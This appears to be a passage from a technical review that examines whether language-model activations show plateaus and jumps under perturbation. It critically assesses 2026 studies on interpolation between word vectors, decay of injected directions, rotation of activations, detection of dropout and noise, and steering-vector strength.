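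This is compatible with plateaus, because a smooth curve can still be flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Marro and colleagues also measured how steep the curves get. They took 50 pairs of objects, asked four yes/no questions about each pair and interpolated in 40 steps. For each curve, they divided the steepest slope by the difference between the highest and lowest values. The average was 6.2, ranging from 5.0 in Llama 3 to 9.3 in Phi-3. If the blend runs from 0 to 1, a straight line would score 1. At 6.2, the answer could cross its whole range in about a sixth of the path.

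The softmax accounts for some of this steepness but probably not all. If "yes" and "no" were the only possible answers and the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" fell at a constant rate, that difference would have to fall from 12.4 to −12.4 to reach a slope of 6.2. This means odds of about 240,000 to 1 at each end, and few answers to everyday questions are likely to be that lopsided.

The average is still hard to interpret because half of the questions have the same correct answer for both objects. Apples and bananas are both fruit, for example, so the probability of "yes" may barely change along the path. Dividing by a very small range can then make a small fluctuation look steep. Averaging only over questions whose correct answers differ between the two objects would give a much better test for jumps.

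When Marro and colleagues asked whether the blend of two words was a fruit, Llama 3 output "yes" at every point in the interpolation. This resembles Janiak and colleagues' result for similar prompts, where the outputs differed little and the relative-distance curves were nearly straight. But the same two words lead to different answers when the question is about redness, so whether two vectors belong to one stable region must depend on the rest of the prompt as well as on the vectors.

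Some paths also pass through outputs that match neither endpoint. When asked for the most common colour of the blend, Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral answered "green" in the middle of the path, and Gemma 2 partly did so. In 21% of the yes/no tests, the probability of an answer was at some point at least 0.05 above or below both of its endpoint values. The share was 32% for Llama 3 and 10% for Gemma 2. A single boundary between two regions is too simple a description of these paths, and a measure that only tracks distance from the first output could miss the intermediate outputs.

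The experiment interpolates between two real vectors, so it is the closest of these studies to a plateau test. However, the blended word is in the middle of the prompt, so its effect can reach the last token only through attention. In Shinkle and Heimersheim's experiment on GPT-2 Large, which changed the last token itself, the plateaus came mostly from the MLP blocks. Recording late-layer distances along the apple-to-banana path would show whether plateaus also appear when the change can reach the last token only through attention.

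Marro and colleagues also varied the attention weight a word receives, which they call its duration. When they shortened the duration of four repetitions of "apple", Llama 3 counted four, three, two or one, depending on the duration. Over 200 such counting questions, the models gave 2.9 times as many distinct answers as they would have if duration had no effect. This evidence is less direct, because changing the duration alters how strongly a vector affects other tokens, not the vector itself. A count also has to change in steps, even if the underlying probabilities change gradually.

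### Changes that shrink and changes that grow

If later layers correct small errors, a small change should shrink as it passes through them. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026, *Detecting the Disturbance*) reported such shrinkage in Llama 3.1 8B. They added a contrastive direction for a concept such as "betrayal" to the residual stream at the tokens of one sentence. Over the following layers, the part of the change along the injected direction decayed exponentially, and the cosine similarity between the altered and normal activations returned toward 1.

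Like the linear filtering that Arora and colleagues described, exponential decay alone does not produce a plateau. If every layer multiplies a change δ by the same factor k, what remains after n layers is

kⁿ · δ.

If each layer multiplies the change by k = 0.9, about 4% of it survives 30 layers. An injection of 2 units leaves 0.08 and an injection of 6 units leaves 0.25, so tripling the injection triples the result. A plateau followed by a jump requires a factor that depends on the size of the change, so that small changes shrink and larger ones survive or grow. Repeating the decay measurement at several injection strengths would test this. If the curves differed only in height, the decay would be linear damping.

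The return of the cosine similarity is even weaker evidence, because residual-stream vectors get longer with depth. A change of 5 units at a right angle to a vector of length 10 gives a cosine similarity of 0.89. If the vector grows to length 50 and the change stays the same, the similarity rises to 0.995 without any correction. The decay along the injected direction is stronger evidence of correction, but it covers only one direction, and later layers may turn the change into something else, such as a different next word.

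Hahami and colleagues use the decay to help explain why Llama could identify which sentence contained an early injection but not a late one. This is doubtful, since a late injection has fewer layers in which to decay. They also suggest that a late injection leaves too few layers for the model to carry the information to the last token and turn it into an answer, which is more convincing.

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) found that changes to activations grew across the layers of a 24-layer model from EleutherAI's Pythia family. They compared rotating an activation with stretching or shrinking it by the same L2 distance. They rotated activations in random directions, not toward a target activation, and changed every token at each layer from 8 to 15. When each rotation moved an activation by 5 units, the distance from the normal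 activations was 35.9 units at layer 15 and 123.8 at the last layer.

Part of the early growth comes from changing the activations eight times, but the distance still grows by a factor of 3.4 after layer 15, when the changes stop. This growth alone does not rule out plateaus, because the distances between ordinary activations also grow with depth. A fair comparison would divide this distance by the distance between the activations of two unrelated texts at the same layer.

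The effect on the model's predictions is harder to reconcile with long plateaus. The table gives the rise in loss for Pythia-410M, from a baseline of 4.107. The angles are calculated for an activation of length 20, the middle of the range that Vardhan and Teja give.

| L2 distance | Angle of one rotation | Rise in loss, length changed | Rise in loss, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3° | 0.009 | 0.368 |
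| 2 | 6° | 0.042 | 0.983 |
| 5 | 14° | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 10 | 29° | 3.262 | 7.061 |
| 20 | 60° | 5.433 | 7.750 |

In Pythia, eight independent rotations of 6° raise the loss by almost 1, even though they add up to only about 16° if the layers in between neither shrink nor amplify them. For a well-calibrated model, the rise in loss is about equal to the average KL divergence, so this is roughly twice the threshold of 0.5 that Heimersheim and Mendel used. In GPT-2 small, a single rotation of up to 40° hardly changed the predictions. The Pythia rotations were also isotropic, the kind of change that affected GPT-2 least.

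Of the outside results, this one fits plateaus least well, but the set-ups are too different to call it a failed replication. Changing every token leaves attention with no intact context, and adding fresh noise at eight layers in a row leaves the model little chance to correct it. Janiak and colleagues mentioned similar plateaus in Pythia without giving numbers, so rotating one token at one early layer of Pythia would be a useful check.

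The relative effects of angle and length matter for the choice of interpolation path. In Pythia, changing an activation's length increased the loss much less than rotating it did, as expected, since LayerNorm divides out the length before each block. In TinyLlama, changing the length did more damage, about five times as much as rotation at small distances. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the difference comes from TinyLlama's RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its typical size without first subtracting its mean. But RMSNorm also removes overall length, so the reason is unclear.

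If some models are sensitive to the length of the activation vector, the dip in length along a straight path could contribute to a jump. Janiak and colleagues interpolated in straight lines in Qwen2, which also uses RMSNorm.

### Thresholds without plateaus

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, measured how strong a disturbance must be before a model can detect it. The range below that minimum looks a lot like a plateau. They tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, showing each model two sentences, disturbing its activations on one of them and asking which one. The disturbance was either Gaussian noise or dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers to zero and scales up the rest. They applied it to the output of every attention and MLP block.

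Weak disturbances left accuracy at chance. The highest dropout rate with no effect on accuracy ranged from 1.2% in Qwen3.8-27B to 36% in Seed-OSS-36B. A dropout rate of p changes a vector by about √(p/(1 − p)) of its length, so these rates change each block's output by about 11% and 75% of its length. The models could still answer simple questions about the disturbed sentences at much higher dropout rates, up to 46% in the least robust models and 86% in Seed-OSS-36B.

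A model can need a minimum strength of noise to answer correctly even without a plateau. Suppose that everything inside a model responds in proportion to the noise. The model leans toward answer A by 2 logits before any noise is added, and its evidence for the right sentence grows by 1 logit per unit of noise. It will answer A every time until the noise reaches 2 units. Since A is right half the time, its accuracy will stay at exactly 50% up to that point and then jump to 100%.

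The same caution applies when Fornasiere and colleagues ask models whether a single sentence was disturbed. In five models, the share of "yes" answers rises in an S-shape as the disturbance gets stronger. In Hahami and colleagues' tests, detection accuracy at the first layer rises from 59.5% to 94.1% when the injection strength doubles from 1 to 2. A steady shift in the logits could produce either result. Hahami and colleagues also found that the injections pushed Llama toward "yes" by almost the same amount when the question had nothing to do with injections.

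Pythia's predictions can change a lot while its choices between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences stay nearly the same. Rotations of 5 units raised its loss by 3.76 but lowered its accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence by only 1.6 percentage points. Someone who measured only that accuracy might have concluded that the rotations were still on a plateau.

Llama compared two injections more accurately when their strengths were further apart. With injections at layer 3 and strengths of 3 and 7, it picked the stronger one 83% of the time. This suggests that some information about strength reaches the output. The result is evidence against a mechanism that removes all injections below a threshold and treats all those above it alike, but not against a plateau with a gentle slope.

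Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can erase a small enough change. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) found that changes below a threshold, which depends on the input, leave the output constant. Slightly larger changes can set off rounding errors that grow chaotically. Above that range, the change in the input affects the output more than rounding errors do. Plateau experiments move activations by a large fraction of the distance between two texts' activations, far above the scale of rounding errors, so rounding cannot explain their flat stretches.

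Text generated under steering can also change abruptly. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports something like a jump for one of five traits, eagerness to use tools. Medium-strength steering made the model worse, while strong steering led to a new, stable behavior. But generated text can exaggerate a small change, because one different word early on affects all the words after it.

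The paper concludes that direction matters as well as size, partly because the model tolerated a vector for autonomy at three times its normal strength but broke down with a vector for deference at the same multiple. But the deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so the comparison does not separate direction from size. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a related problem in steering a 2-billion-parameter model with SAE features. Its steering strengths scaled with the length of the activations, which rose from about 75 at layer 22 to 188 at layer 24. The same setting therefore produced a perturbation about 2.5 times as large at the later layer, and the model's text became incoherent.
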